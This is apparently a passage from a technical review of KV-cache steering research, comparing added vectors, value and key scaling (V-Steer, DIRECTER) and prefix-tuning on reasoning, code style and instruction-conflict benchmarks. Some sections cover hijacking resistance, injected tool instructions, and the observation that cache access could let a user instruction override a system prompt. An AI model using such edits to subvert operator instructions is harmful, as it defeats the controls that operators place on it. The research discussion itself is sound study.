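GSM8K is the exception. Belitsky and colleagues' explanation is that the models have probably seen so many problems of this kind in training that they write out worked solutions anyway, which leaves little for the edit to add. Consistent with this, steering changed the average length of GSM8K answers by only a few tokens for most models. But at least Qwen2 still had room to improve, since the step-by-step prompt raised its score from 17.4% to 24.9%, while cache steering raised it only to 18.0%.

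The grid search also chose weaker edits for GSM8K, with value coefficients of 1 to 3, compared with 4 to 10 on the other benchmarks. So the results don't show whether GSM8K answers stayed the same length because the models already reasoned, or because stronger edits lowered accuracy and the search rejected them.

### Longer answers and better answers

Cache steering made answers far longer on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Averaged over all four benchmarks, the models wrote 74 to 160 tokens per answer with no intervention, 162 to 211 with the step-by-step prompt, and 225 to 329 with cache steering, depending on the model. The steered answers usually set out the relevant considerations and then went through the options one by one. The edit almost certainly changes the form of answers as Belitsky and colleagues intended.

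Accuracy didn't closely follow answer length. On ARC-Challenge, SmolLM2's answers grew from 22 tokens to 315, and its accuracy rose from 24.3% to 27.1%. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. SmolLM2 also stayed close to guessing on CommonsenseQA and PIQA, whatever the length of its answers. The 1-billion-parameter Llama's answers on PIQA grew from 142 tokens to 449, but its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.8%. The 3-billion-parameter Llama showed the clearest improvement, rising from 74.3% to 79.3% on ARC-Challenge with answers about 60% longer. The edit may elicit reasoning that a model can already do and add mostly words where it can't, but six models are too few to establish this.

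One published example shows how the extra reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. A question asks how the invention of the windshield wiper most likely helped people. Without steering, the small Llama correctly answers that it made driving safer in bad weather. The steered model's reasoning starts from the fact that wipers improve visibility, but then wrongly concludes that their main benefit was less time spent stopping and starting the car. The model picks the option that wipers kept people from driving too fast.

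Some of the measured errors come from scoring. To get an answer from a long reply, Belitsky and colleagues append "So the correct choice is", let the model write ten more tokens, and search the result for a label. If they find none, they make the model choose among the valid labels. They acknowledge that mistakes are still common at this stage, and that models sometimes reason to the right option but name the wrong letter. Long answers leave more room for such mistakes than answers that open with the letter, so scoring may understate the gains from steering. Someone would have to check the answers by hand to find out by how much.

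They also tested Llama 3.1 70B on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, cache steering raised accuracy from 40.4% to 44.95%, or nine more correct answers. The step-by-step prompt reached the same accuracy, and the two together reached 48.0%. On a subset of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, steering raised accuracy more, from 66.2% to 73.6%. The prompt lowered it to 62.7%, and combining the prompt with steering gave 65.0%, slightly below the unsteered score. On ARC-Challenge, the model's accuracy was already 93% and barely changed.

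Belitsky and colleagues take these results as a sign that cache steering works better on larger models. The MATH result is the study's best evidence that the edit can improve answers and not just lengthen them, because the gain is large and the prompt doesn't produce it. But it comes from one model on one subset, with a single score per condition. The benchmarks also differ from those in most of the small-model tests, so they could equally explain the apparent effect of model size.

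### How much the settings matter

Steering methods often fail when the strength is slightly wrong. To test how sensitive their method is, Belitsky and colleagues varied one setting at a time for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy stayed between 53.1% and 55.7% with 100 to 1,000 pairs of prompts. Using one solved example per prompt gave better accuracy (55.8%) than any other number tried, and using three gave 52.4%. Varying the key coefficient from 0 to 0.4 made little difference, with the highest accuracy (56.4%) at 0.3. When the value coefficient varied from 1 to 10, accuracy peaked at 55.0% with a coefficient of 6 and fell below 52% with coefficients above 8.

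They conclude that the method is robust. That seems right for the model's ability to produce a usable answer, since even the worst settings lower the score by only a few points. But several settings in the sweep fall below the unsteered model's 53.7% on this benchmark, and the spread between good and bad settings is larger than the 1.4-point gain in the main results. Similar accuracy across settings is less reassuring when the gain is that small, because an edit with no effect on accuracy would also look stable.

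The best value coefficient also differs across models. A coefficient of 10 was too strong for the small Llama on ARC-Challenge, yet the grid search selected it for Qwen2 on the same benchmark. Belitsky and colleagues note that good values fall in consistent ranges, so a starting value of 6 will probably give reasonable results, but an operator will need to check.

### Five styles of reasoning

If a cache edit can make a model reason, it might also control the style of reasoning. Belitsky and colleagues wrote five kinds of solution for each of 20 ARC-Challenge questions: numbered steps, a strategy followed by its execution, a causal chain of "if" and "then", a deduction with each premise in square brackets, and an analogy. They computed one vector per style and applied each to SmolLM2 on 20 new questions.

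Numbered steps and causal chains appeared in 95% of the answers, and analogies in 90%. The other two styles did much worse, with 35% for strategy and execution and 15% for bracketed deductions. (Their discussion of these failures gives slightly different figures, half and one in ten. With 20 answers per style, a few borderline judgements would account for it.)

The default strength was too weak for bracketed deductions and apparently too strong for the strategy style. Most answers steered toward bracketed deductions contained a word or phrase in brackets and then continued as ordinary prose. Belitsky and colleagues suspect that the format was rare in the model's training data, so the edit could start the pattern but not sustain it. The strategy vector produced the loops of "Strategy:" described earlier.

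Their example of all five styles uses a question about a planet that rotates faster after a meteorite impact. The correct answer is that its days become shorter. The answer by analogy begins with the claim that planets with higher rotation rates tend to have more massive cores, and the one with brackets says that the planet's density will decrease. The vectors changed the form of the model's arguments, but the model couldn't supply a good argument. That may be enough for someone who only wants answers in a fixed format.

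### An outside test on a different task

As of autumn 2026, no other group appears to have published a rerun of the reasoning benchmarks. Some later work changed the design instead. Liu and colleagues used inserted slots, and *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) intervenes during prefill in models that process images as well as text.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to an independent test in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. They used Belitsky and colleagues' published code to try to make Qwen2.5-32B work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The score, from 0 to 2, combines how well an answer expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. Cache steering scored 0.180, while a steering vector that Bao and colleagues trained for the purpose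 and applied at every token scored 0.919.

That is a poor result, but it is weaker evidence about steering reasoning than about steering concepts, and the comparison was uneven. They used a key coefficient of 0 and a value coefficient of 6 without tuning, because of the method's reported robustness. They tested cache steering on ten concepts, while the 0.919 matches their result on a larger set, although the best score for this kind of vector on the ten was nearly the same (0.93).

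More importantly, one vector came from training and the other from a difference of means. Difference-of-means vectors score poorly on this benchmark even when added to the residual stream at every token, with 0.297 and 0.322 on two smaller models. Bao and colleagues also trained a vector that they add at only four tokens of the prompt. It affects the answer mainly through the cache, and it scored 1.049 on Qwen2.5-32B. So the cache can evidently carry a concept into an answer, and the weak point is more likely the difference-of-means vector, or its untuned strength, than the use of the cache.

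### Steering code style through values alone

Pustovit built his vectors from pairs of code examples. One example in each pair checks its inputs and handles errors. The other skips the checks and makes common mistakes, with the same structure and variable names. He ran the good and bad examples through the model and added the difference between their cached values to the cache of a new prompt, leaving the keys alone:

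$$V_l^* = V_l + \alpha\,\big(V_l^{\text{good}} - V_l^{\text{bad}}\big), \qquad K_l^* = K_l.$$

The capital letters stand for the whole cache at layer $l$, so the formula applies to every position of the prompt, not just the last token. That is probably why he can use smaller coefficients than Belitsky and colleagues. A value edit changes a head's output in proportion to the attention the edited positions receive. If the last prompt token receives a fifth of a head's attention, an edit there alone needs five times the coefficient to produce the same shift as an edit to every position the head attends to.

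He tested Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 15 coding tasks. A program scored each answer from 0 to 9 by counting defensive patterns, such as error handling and type checks. He also measured the share of outputs that were syntactically valid, which he calls coherence.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Score, Qwen3-8B | Score, Llama 3.1 8B | Coherence, Qwen3-8B | Coherence, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 100% | 100% |
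| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.87 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 2.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 1.93 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.93 | 20% | 100% |
| 5.0 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 27% | 93% |
| 7.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 27% |

A stronger edit makes the code more defensive up to a point, after which the results get worse, abruptly for Qwen and gradually for Llama. Qwen does best at a strength of 2.0, but at 3.0, the next strength tested, only a fifth of its outputs are valid. Llama does best at 1.5, and all its outputs are still valid at 3.0. A strength tested only on Llama could therefore produce mostly invalid code on Qwen.

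The gains are small in absolute terms. A rise from 0.60 to 1.93 means the program found 29 defensive patterns instead of 9 across Qwen's 15 answers. Neither measure tests whether the code works.

Putting the examples in the prompt worked much better, with scores of 3.67 for Qwen and 3.80 for Llama. Pustovit describes the value edit as about half as strong. Its gain over the unsteered model was about 43% of the gain from the prompt, on both models. The number of examples hardly mattered for the edit, since five pairs and thirty gave the same score on Qwen at a strength of 1.0. Fewer examples worked better in the prompt (4.13 instead of 3.67), so the edit is slightly further behind the best available prompt.

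To find out which layers matter, he applied the edit to a third of them at a time. On Qwen, the middle third alone scored 1.93, the same as all layers. The first third scored 1.20 and the last third 0.67, barely above the unsteered model. On Llama, the middle third scored 2.27, against 2.47 for all layers, and neither of the other thirds helped. This fits the general view that a model's middle layers hold its more abstract information about a text. Editing only the middle third also takes less storage.

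### Adding two directions at once

An operator might want to combine several edits. Pustovit computed a second vector, for documentation (comments, type hints and descriptions of functions), and added it together with the first:

$$V_l^* = V_l + \alpha_A\,\Delta V_{A,l} + \alpha_B\,\Delta V_{B,l}.$$

On Qwen, combining the two vectors works well. The defensive vector alone gives a defensive score of 1.27, and the documentation vector alone gives a documentation score of 3.80. Together they give 1.67 and 3.40, so each score is close to or above what its vector achieves alone. Pustovit attributes this to the two vectors being almost exactly at right angles (a cosine similarity of 0.0003).

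The Llama results are harder to interpret. The combination scores higher on both measures than either vector alone. But the documentation vector raises the defensive score slightly more than the defensive vector does (1.93 against 1.87), and the defensive vector gives the higher documentation score (3.80 against 3.53). The two vectors are nearly at right angles in Llama too, but this doesn't guarantee that they have separate effects. Perhaps both mostly push the model towards longer, more thorough code.

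The same experiment shows roughly how noisy the scores are. With the defensive vector at a strength of 2.0, Qwen scores 1.93 in the first sweep and 1.27 here, while the unsteered model scores 0.60 and 0.40. On Llama, the gain over the unsteered model drops from 1.00 to 0.40. Fifteen tasks are too few to measure the size of any of these effects precisely, but it seems fairly safe to conclude that value edits affect coding style on both models.

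### What steering costs in facts

Pustovit tested whether Qwen could still use information from its context while being steered toward a different style. The test used 200 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from two passages. He loaded the relevant passages as a precomputed cache and added a vector for formal, detailed writing to the values in the middle layers. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected phrase.

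| Strength $\alpha$ | Formality score | Words per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 35 | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 43 | 72.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 45 | 73.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 49 | 67.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 53 | 55.0% |
| 2.0 | 0.32 | 55 | 40.5% |

Up to 0.7, the edit makes answers somewhat longer and more formal at no measurable cost. At 1.0 the model gets 11 fewer questions right, and at 2.0 it gets 64 fewer. The scoring rule can't easily explain the loss, because a longer answer has more chances to contain the right phrase. And a strength of 2.0 is the one at which Qwen's code was both at its most defensive and entirely valid, so fluent output is no proof that the facts have survived. (The vectors differ, so the two scales needn't match exactly.)

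Steering damaged the model's recall of facts learned in training as well as facts in the cache. With no passages loaded, the model answered 20.5% of the questions correctly, and steering at 2.0 reduced this to 15.0%.

Pustovit suggests that knowledge and style coexist at low strength because they occupy mostly different parts of the cache. The passages use keys and values at every layer, whereas the vector changes only the values in the middle layers. He also concedes that knowledge and style can't be fully independent, because the strength has to be lowered when both are present. A simpler explanation would be that any large enough addition to the values obscures what they held before. Adding a random vector of the same length would distinguish the two explanations. If it did equal damage, the damage wouldn't depend on the content of the steering vector.

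Putting the passages and a style instruction in the prompt as ordinary text works better than the edit here too. The model got 77.5% right with a formality score of 0.26, which is better on both measures than the edit at any strength that left accuracy intact. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the prompts must have differed in some other way. With no steering, the model's answers averaged 35 words when the passages came from the cache and 11 when they came as text, though a correctly loaded cache should have made no difference. Even without that problem, the edit probably wouldn't do better than text, but it does save prompt tokens.

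### Do keys tolerate addition?

The two studies' results for keys seem to conflict. When Pustovit added difference vectors to both the keys and the values at a strength of 1.0, only 27% of outputs stayed coherent. In Belitsky and colleagues' sweep, small additions to the keys did no harm and may have helped slightly.

The two studies conflict much less than they seem to. The highest key coefficient in the sweep was 0.4, so they never tested the same strength. The grid search almost always selected a key coefficient of zero, with 0.2 for Qwen2 on CommonsenseQA as the one clear exception. The evidence that models tolerate changes to the keys therefore comes mainly from a single sweep with one model and one benchmark. That sweep's measure can also miss damage, since a multiple-choice answer can be right even if the text before it is damaged, whereas a single misplaced bracket makes code invalid.

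Strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the number of edited positions also differs. Belitsky and colleagues change one token's key. If that goes wrong, later tokens attend too much or too little to that position, but the ranking of the other positions stays the same. Pustovit's edit changes keys throughout the cache. Suppose it raises the attention scores of half the positions by 2 and lowers the rest by 2. Of two positions that used to get equal attention, one may now get 55 times as much as the other, and the model can hardly retrieve the relevant words from the context. Zeng and colleagues cite this coupling of positions through the softmax as a reason their method edits values.

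Pustovit blames rotary position embedding, which gives keys from different positions different rotations. Whether this applies depends on how he lined up the three caches, which is unclear because his formula has no index for position. If the good example, the bad example and the new prompt correspond token by token, all the keys he combines at one position have the same rotation, and the result is a normal key for that position. The size of the change would then be the more likely cause. If the positions don't correspond, his explanation stands.

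A direct test would raise the key coefficient from 0 to 1, at one position and at all of them, with and without a correction for rotation. Neither study did this. For now, the differences in strength and number of positions seem enough to explain the disagreement, and rotation may or may not have made it worse.

Some independent evidence suggests that values matter more than keys. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) cites an experiment that reused base models' caches in their instruction-tuned versions. Most of the models became more harmful, and the reused values contributed more to this than the reused keys. But keys can be the better target when the edit multiplies instead of adding. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), scaling the cached keys consistently beat scaling the cached values.

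## Experiments that scale cached entries up or down

A scaling edit only multiplies entries already in the cache, whereas Belitsky and colleagues and Pustovit add a vector computed from other prompts. Scaling adds no new direction, so the operator needs no contrasting prompts and chooses only which positions to scale and by how much. Scaling a value changes how much a token contributes, and scaling a key changes the token's attention score without changing its positional information.

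Scaling a value resembles changing the attention weight on it, since

$$o_t^* = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\,(m_i v_i) = \sum_{i \le t} (a_{t,i}\, m_i)\, v_i.$$

Suppose a head gives 5% of its attention to an instruction in the system prompt and 20% to a conflicting one from the user. Scaling their cached values by 3.5 and 0.25 makes the two contribute as though they had 17.5% and 5%, and leaves the other 75% unchanged. Editing the attention weights would change that 75%, because the weights have to sum to one. It would also be slower, because fast attention software never stores the full table of weights, so a method that edits them has to use slower code at every token. On Llama 3.1 8B, Zeng and colleagues measured 24.7 milliseconds per token for such a method, 10.4 for value scaling and 10.3 with no steering.

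An earlier method, *LLMSTEER* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), also prepared a cache once so that every later question about a document could reuse it. It increased the attention on selected tokens while the model processed the document.

### How V-Steer chooses what to scale

Zeng and colleagues propose V-Steer for conflicts between a system prompt and a user's message, such as when the system prompt asks for an answer in English and the user asks for one in French. The operator marks the instruction the model should follow, here the system prompt's, and the one it should disregard.

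V-Steer then looks for heads in which the losing instruction has more influence. The model runs prefill and predicts the first token of its answer, say "Je". For each head, Zeng and colleagues calculate how much each prompt position $i$ adds to the score of that token:

$$c_i = a_{T,i}\;\, r_y \cdot (W_O v_i).$$

Here $T$ is the last position of the prompt, $y$ is the predicted token, and $r_y$ is the vector that the model compares with the final residual stream to get the token's score. This technique has the name direct logit attribution, a logit being such a score. Adding up $c_i$ over each instruction gives two totals for the head, and V-Steer selects the head if

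$$\phi_{\text{user}} > \phi_{\text{system}} + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold. In the selected heads it multiplies the values of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. Zeng and colleagues chose the factors on a separate set of 30 artificial conflicts. Where several heads share one set of values, V-Steer edits the shared values if any head in the group meets the condition.

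Suppose a head adds 0.9 to the score of "Je" through the user's instruction and subtracts 0.1 through the system's. If the attention weights stay the same, the edit changes these contributions to 0.225 and −0.35, so their total falls from 0.8 to −0.125. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the total will fall. If the user's instruction adds 0.5 and the system's adds 0.3, the head still qualifies, and the edit raises the total from 0.8 to 1.175.

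The attribution also leaves out what later layers do with a head's output. To check whether this matters, Zeng and colleagues selected heads with gradients, which account for the later layers, and got almost the same results. A harder problem is that the first word may have little to do with the conflict. One of their examples sets "at least 10 sentences" against "fewer than 5 sentences", and a blog post could open with the same word in either case.

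### How often the system prompt wins

The first benchmark, Control Illusion, consists of pairs of instructions that can't both be obeyed, and a program checks which one the answer follows. Zeng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, with short and long wordings and two prompt layouts. The models followed the system prompt in 4% to 18% of cases without an edit and in 70% to 92% with V-Steer. Adding "You must always follow this constraint." to the system prompt brought the rate to 32% at most. Multiplying the attention weights gave rates of 58% to 79%, lower than V-Steer's in every setting.

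In another test, both instructions came from the user but were attributed to people of different standing, such as a CEO and an intern. Zeng and colleagues suppressed the instruction from the person of higher standing, and the share of answers that followed it fell from 31–61% to 8–23%. So the edit can favour whichever instruction the operator picks, and someone with access to the cache could presumably use it to make a user's instruction override the system prompt.

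The second benchmark, IHEval, covers more realistic conflicts, including some with earlier messages and tool output. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B in percent. The reminder is a paragraph in the prompt that tells the model which sources take priority.

| Task | No edit | Reminder | V-Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following rules, one turn | 14.5 | 16.0 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| Following rules, several turns | 20.1 | 18.0 | 64.5 | 62.9 |
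| Extracting information | 21.8 | 7.7 | 51.6 | 41.7 |
| Generating text | 7.1 | 16.6 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Classifying text | 0.1 | 8.4 | 34.1 | 99.2 |
| Resisting hijacking | 19.2 | 32.3 | 58.7 | 65.9 |
| Withholding protected information | 11.3 | 21.2 | 19.4 | 42.4 |
| Tool use, intrinsic conflict | 7.8 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Tool use, injected instruction | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Average | 11.3 | 14.4 | 38.3 | 47.6 |

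V-Steer works best on rules about the form of an answer. It does little for withholding information and nothing useful for conflicts that arrive through tools, as many attacks on AI agents do. Adding the reminder raises the average by 9 points, but about 7 of those points come from the classification task.

Zeng and colleagues claim that V-Steer matches or beats the best training-based method on three of four models, but this holds only with the reminder added, and the margins are 0.4 to 1.7 points. V-Steer alone is ahead on one of the four. On the safety tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, one training-based method reached 85.5%, compared with 39.1% for V-Steer and 54.2% for V-Steer with the reminder. Still, V-Steer needs no training, so getting this close on the overall score is a strong result.

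### What the edit costs on ordinary tasks

An operator might leave such an edit on all the time. When the two instructions agreed, V-Steer lowered Llama's average on IHEval by 2 points, but resistance to hijacking fell by 8.6 points and the score for withholding information fell by 7.5. Because the edit weakens safety when the instructions don't conflict, the operator would need some way to detect conflicts before applying it.

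General benchmarks contain no conflicting instructions to mark, so Zeng and colleagues used V-Simple, a cruder variant that boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message. At the default factors, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.1% to 57.6%, and its scores on two other benchmarks fell by about 2 points each. The researchers expected some loss because the suppressed message contains the question.

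V-Simple also did badly on the IHEval tasks in which the user supplies a text to work on. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.1% on these with no edit, 45.5% with V-Steer and 15.4% with V-Simple. For these tasks, V-Steer's rules for marking spans exclude the user's final message from suppression. Suppressing a whole message can evidently damage the text the model has to work on as well as the instruction.

Very strong boosts cause another kind of damage. Zeng and colleagues varied the boost and suppression factors on IHEval, with 30 examples per task. When suppression removed the losing span's values entirely, raising the boost from 2.5-fold to 5-fold cut classification accuracy from 95% to 27%. Resistance to hijacking rose from 30% to 90% over the same range, but they attribute such gains to text so degenerate that the hijack fails too. Most of this change is not visible in the average, which fell only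 from 42.0% to 38.7%.

### Facts in the suppressed span

None of these benchmarks directly tests whether a fact in the suppressed text survives. A pseudonymous developer tested this and published the results on an interactive web page, *Turn the knob. Watch the fact go*, which has not been peer reviewed. The developer had written a rule into a production system prompt, and a user persuaded the model to abandon it in all 18 attempts. V-Steer looked like a possible remedy.

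In the developer's test conversations, the system prompt has changed since the user's earlier messages, which contain an outdated rule and a fact, such as an order number or the time of a flight. The user now asks about the fact, and the model should give it while obeying the new rule. The edit boosts the system prompt and suppresses everything older than the prompt's last change. Ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters each answered six questions under six rules, at three levels of boost and seven of suppression, giving 7,560 answers, all with greedy decoding.

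A suppression of 0.50 halves the values, and one of 0.95 reduces them to a twentieth of their original size. To measure lost facts, the developer stopped each model where the fact should appear and checked whether the true word was still its most likely next word.

| Suppression | New rule wins, no boost | New rule wins, fourfold boost | Facts lost, no boost | Facts lost, fourfold boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
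| None | 13% | 13% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 63% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.65 | 54% | 68% | 11% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 58% | 68% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.85 | 60% | 69% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 61% | 69% | 77% | 77% |

With the fourfold boost, the weakest suppression gains 50 of the method's possible 56 points of obedience and loses 4% of the facts. The strongest suppression gains 6 more points and loses another 73% of the facts. V-Steer's default suppression of 0.75 loses 29%. An operator with conversations like these would do better to use 0.50, although the model would still follow the old rule more than a third of the time.

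The mistakes can be hard to notice because the model's next-best guess usually looks reasonable. For example, a dog called Bagr becomes Bagel, and a wrong order number still looks like an order number. Some failures are more obvious. Qwen2.5-7B answered in French when it was supposed to write in capital letters, and in 15 of its 756 answers, Llama 3.1 8B gave the answer and then checked it endlessly.

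To test whether facts were lost because they were in the suppressed span, the developer marked the message containing the fact as newer, which put it outside the span without changing its words or its place in the conversation. At the strongest suppression, the share of facts recalled rose from 11% to 100% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 6% to 100% on Qwen3-4B and from 0% to 94% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This result, the most convincing on the page, rules out general damage to the model's memory as the main cause. Pustovit's added vectors also reduced recall of facts, but whether general damage was the main cause there remains an open question.

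The loss occurs because a scaling edit selects cached entries by position rather than by meaning, so it reduces everything the values at those positions contribute through the edited heads. In one head of Llama 3.1 8B, the developer measured 25% of the attention on the flight time and 2% on the outdated rule. Suppressing both by the same factor therefore reduces the flight time's contribution by a much larger amount than the rule's.

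The two sets of results disagree about whether boosting works without suppression. In the developer's test, boosting the system prompt fourfold without suppression had no effect on obedience. But when Zeng and colleagues used V-Simple on Llama 3.1 8B with the boost alone, obedience on one part of Control Illusion rose from 6.8% to 42.5%. Adding the default suppression of 0.75 raised it to 82.9%, so the boost and the suppression each added a similar amount. They also conclude from their sweep on IHEval that boosting matters more than suppressing, but they never switched suppression off in that sweep. The two sets of tests use different conversations and mostly different models, and nobody has published a comparison on the same prompts. It is safest to conclude that a boost alone works for some conflicts and that suppression accounts for much of the effect in both sets of tests.

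### Whether the choice of heads makes the edit narrow

V-Steer's selection of heads ought to limit collateral damage, since a head that only remembers the flight time has no reason to qualify. On Llama 3.1 8B, though, the rule flagged 96% of the shared sets of values in the developer's conversations. Each set serves four heads. If every head qualified on the toss of a coin, the chance that at least one of four did would be

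$$1 - 0.5^4 = 93.75\%.$$

Individual heads qualified 50.4% of the time, close to chance. When the developer swapped the two spans, the share of flagged sets fell only slightly, from 96.1% to 95.8%.

The developer's conclusion that the score carries no real signal goes a little too far, because a test can select half of the heads and still select the right half. Swapping the spans is also weak evidence, because the any-of-four rule would flag nearly everything in both directions even if the scores were accurate. The results do show that the edit wasn't narrow. When the threshold was raised so that only the most lopsided heads were edited, every fact survived, but the old rule won in 32 of 36 cases.

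Zeng and colleagues tested the head selection on Control Illusion with Llama 3.1 8B. Editing the selected heads gave 83.5% obedience in the simplest setting, editing all heads gave 83.9%, and editing a random half gave 58.6%. Editing only the unselected heads gave 5.4%, slightly below the unedited model. They conclude that the rule finds the heads that matter. However, the results would be the same if the rule had selected nearly all the heads here too, because the few left over would have little effect.

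Selecting heads did seem to reduce repetition. Editing only the selected heads produced repetitive loops in about 0.02% of answers, compared with 0.29% when editing all heads. Oddly, editing only the unselected heads produced the most loops, at 0.38%. On this evidence, selecting heads doesn't improve accuracy over editing them all, but it may prevent a rare failure.

### A known sentence, a whole turn, or no text at all

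A defender of V-Steer could object that the developer applied it to the wrong text, and the developer grants this. On Control Illusion, Zeng and colleagues suppress only the words of the losing instruction, about 5 to 20 tokens whose positions they know in advance. The developer suppressed whole messages because a running service has a record of when each message arrived, but not of which sentences in it are out of date.

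The reply works less well for IHEval, where Zeng and colleagues also suppress every earlier user and assistant message in full and use the benchmark's annotations to find the conflicting instruction in the last message. The scores measure whether the model follows the right instruction, so they might not show that it has lost other information from the history, such as an order number.

A second model could look for the exact text of the conflicting instructions. When Zeng and colleagues gave a language model one worked example and asked it to extract them, V-Steer did nearly as well as with the true spans, though the prompts were short and artificial and always contained a conflict. Using attention patterns alone to find the spans worked much worse, giving 34.2% obedience in a setting where suppressing the whole user message gave 82.9%.

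An operator who knows which words the model should disregard could delete them instead of scaling their cached entries. *Turn the knob. Watch the fact go* notes that nobody has compared V-Steer with deletion. The developer gives two reasons to prefer scaling. Deletion moves every later token to a new position and invalidates its cached entries, whereas scaling leaves the rest of the cache usable. Scaling also keeps the request in the context, so the model can decline it openly.

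The first reason applies to long conversations with a stored cache. For a single new prompt, V-Steer needs a full prefill anyway, and deleting a sentence beforehand would slightly reduce the computation. The two edits also differ in effect because, by the time V-Steer acts, later tokens in the prompt have already attended to the losing instruction, and their cached entries retain information from it. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* found that such later tokens can carry most of a decision. This may partly explain why the model still followed the old rule 31% of the time when the edit had removed 95% of the rule's values.

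### Scaling keys, with a check at every token

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim) scales keys instead of values. Its method, DIRECTER, multiplies the cached keys of the user's instructions by 100 to make a model follow them more closely. This problem is easier than the one V-Steer addresses because no other instruction conflicts with the user's.

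DIRECTER is not a one-shot edit. After prefill, it ranks the layers once by how much scaling each layer's keys changes the model's internal state. From then on it decides anew at every token whether to scale and in how many layers:

1. The model predicts the next token from the unscaled cache.
2. If the runner-up has less than half the probability of the favourite, DIRECTER keeps the favourite and skips the remaining steps.
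3. Otherwise it scales the keys in all layers and predicts again. It accepts the new favourite if the unscaled prediction gave that token at least half the probability of the original one.
4. If the new favourite fails this test, DIRECTER halves the number of scaled layers, dropping the least influential, and tries again. If every attempt fails, it uses the original prediction.

To avoid oversteering, Kang and Kim vary the number of layers they edit, because changing the scaling factor gives them almost no control. Their results hardly changed between factors of 10 and 100,000, probably because scaling a key multiplies its attention score by the same factor. A factor of 100 turns a score of 2 into 200 and a score of −2 into −200, so a position already gets either nearly all of the attention or none of it, and larger factors can't change much.

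On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, DIRECTER raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 77.5% to 81.8%. DIRECTER's check matters more on arithmetic problems that require an answer in a strict format. With SpotLight, a method that increases attention to the instructions, the model got the format right 98.8% of the time at the recommended setting, but the share of problems it solved fell from 82.7% to 38.0%. With DIRECTER, it got the format right 99.1% of the time and solved 86.9% of the problems.

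Kang and Kim also ran DIRECTER without the check, scaling a fixed number of layers throughout. This should amount to a one-shot edit, since scaling the same prompt keys at every token is equivalent to scaling them once and leaving them scaled. At a factor of 100, scaling one or two layers helped slightly, but scaling more made accuracy fall steeply. A smaller factor might have done better, but they don't report one without the check.

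Only part of the gain comes from emphasising the instructions. Scaling randomly chosen prompt tokens, with the check in place, still gave 79.2%, which is roughly 40% of the improvement. Results varied by about 1 point between runs, so this share is uncertain.

Scaling keys and scaling values both beat the unsteered model, and scaling keys did better at every factor tested. Kang and Kim suspect that this is related to the different roles of keys and values in attention but leave the question open. One possible reason is that the effect of a key edit is limited, because an attention weight can't exceed 1, while multiplying a value by 100 multiplies its contribution by 100. The check would then reject value scaling more often. If so, the result is weak evidence about the small factors that V-Steer uses.

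Scaling keys is also a poor way to weaken an instruction. Multiplying a key by 0.25 lowers an attention score of 4 to 1, but it raises a score of −4 to −1, which increases the attention to that entry. Multiplying a value by 0.25 always cuts its contribution to a quarter.

With the check, DIRECTER takes 1.16 seconds to produce the first token, compared with 0.03 without steering, and overall speed drops by about 16%. The check would also prevent DIRECTER from resolving many of the conflicts that V-Steer targets. If a model gives "Je" a probability of 90%, no English word can have more than 10%, so the check would leave the French answer unchanged. But it might block some of the false facts in the developer's experiment, where the replacement sometimes had a probability of one in a hundred billion before the edit.

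## Experiments that replace or insert cached entries

An operator can also replace cached keys and values with new ones, or insert new ones alongside them. Scaling only strengthens or weakens what the prompt already supplies, and an added steering vector usually carries one trait. New entries can carry a whole character description or a page of advice, because later tokens can attend to each entry separately.

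### Trained entries came first

This idea is older than cache steering. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, placed a short block of trained keys and values in front of the input at every layer of GPT-2 and left the model's weights alone. Each task needed about 250,000 trained numbers, or roughly 0.1% of the model's parameters. On a task that turns tables of restaurant data into sentences, the medium-sized GPT-2 scored 69.7 with a prefix and 68.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, which updates every weight. (The score, BLEU, measures overlap with reference sentences.)

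Li and Liang also tried training vectors only at the bottom of the model and letting it compute the entries in the layers above. The best score then fell to 62.2, so setting each layer's entries separately helped a lot. When they put the trained entries after the input instead of before it, the score fell only slightly, to between 66.7 and 67.9. They think it fell because entries placed after the input can't affect how the model processes it. An edit made after prefill can't affect that processing either.

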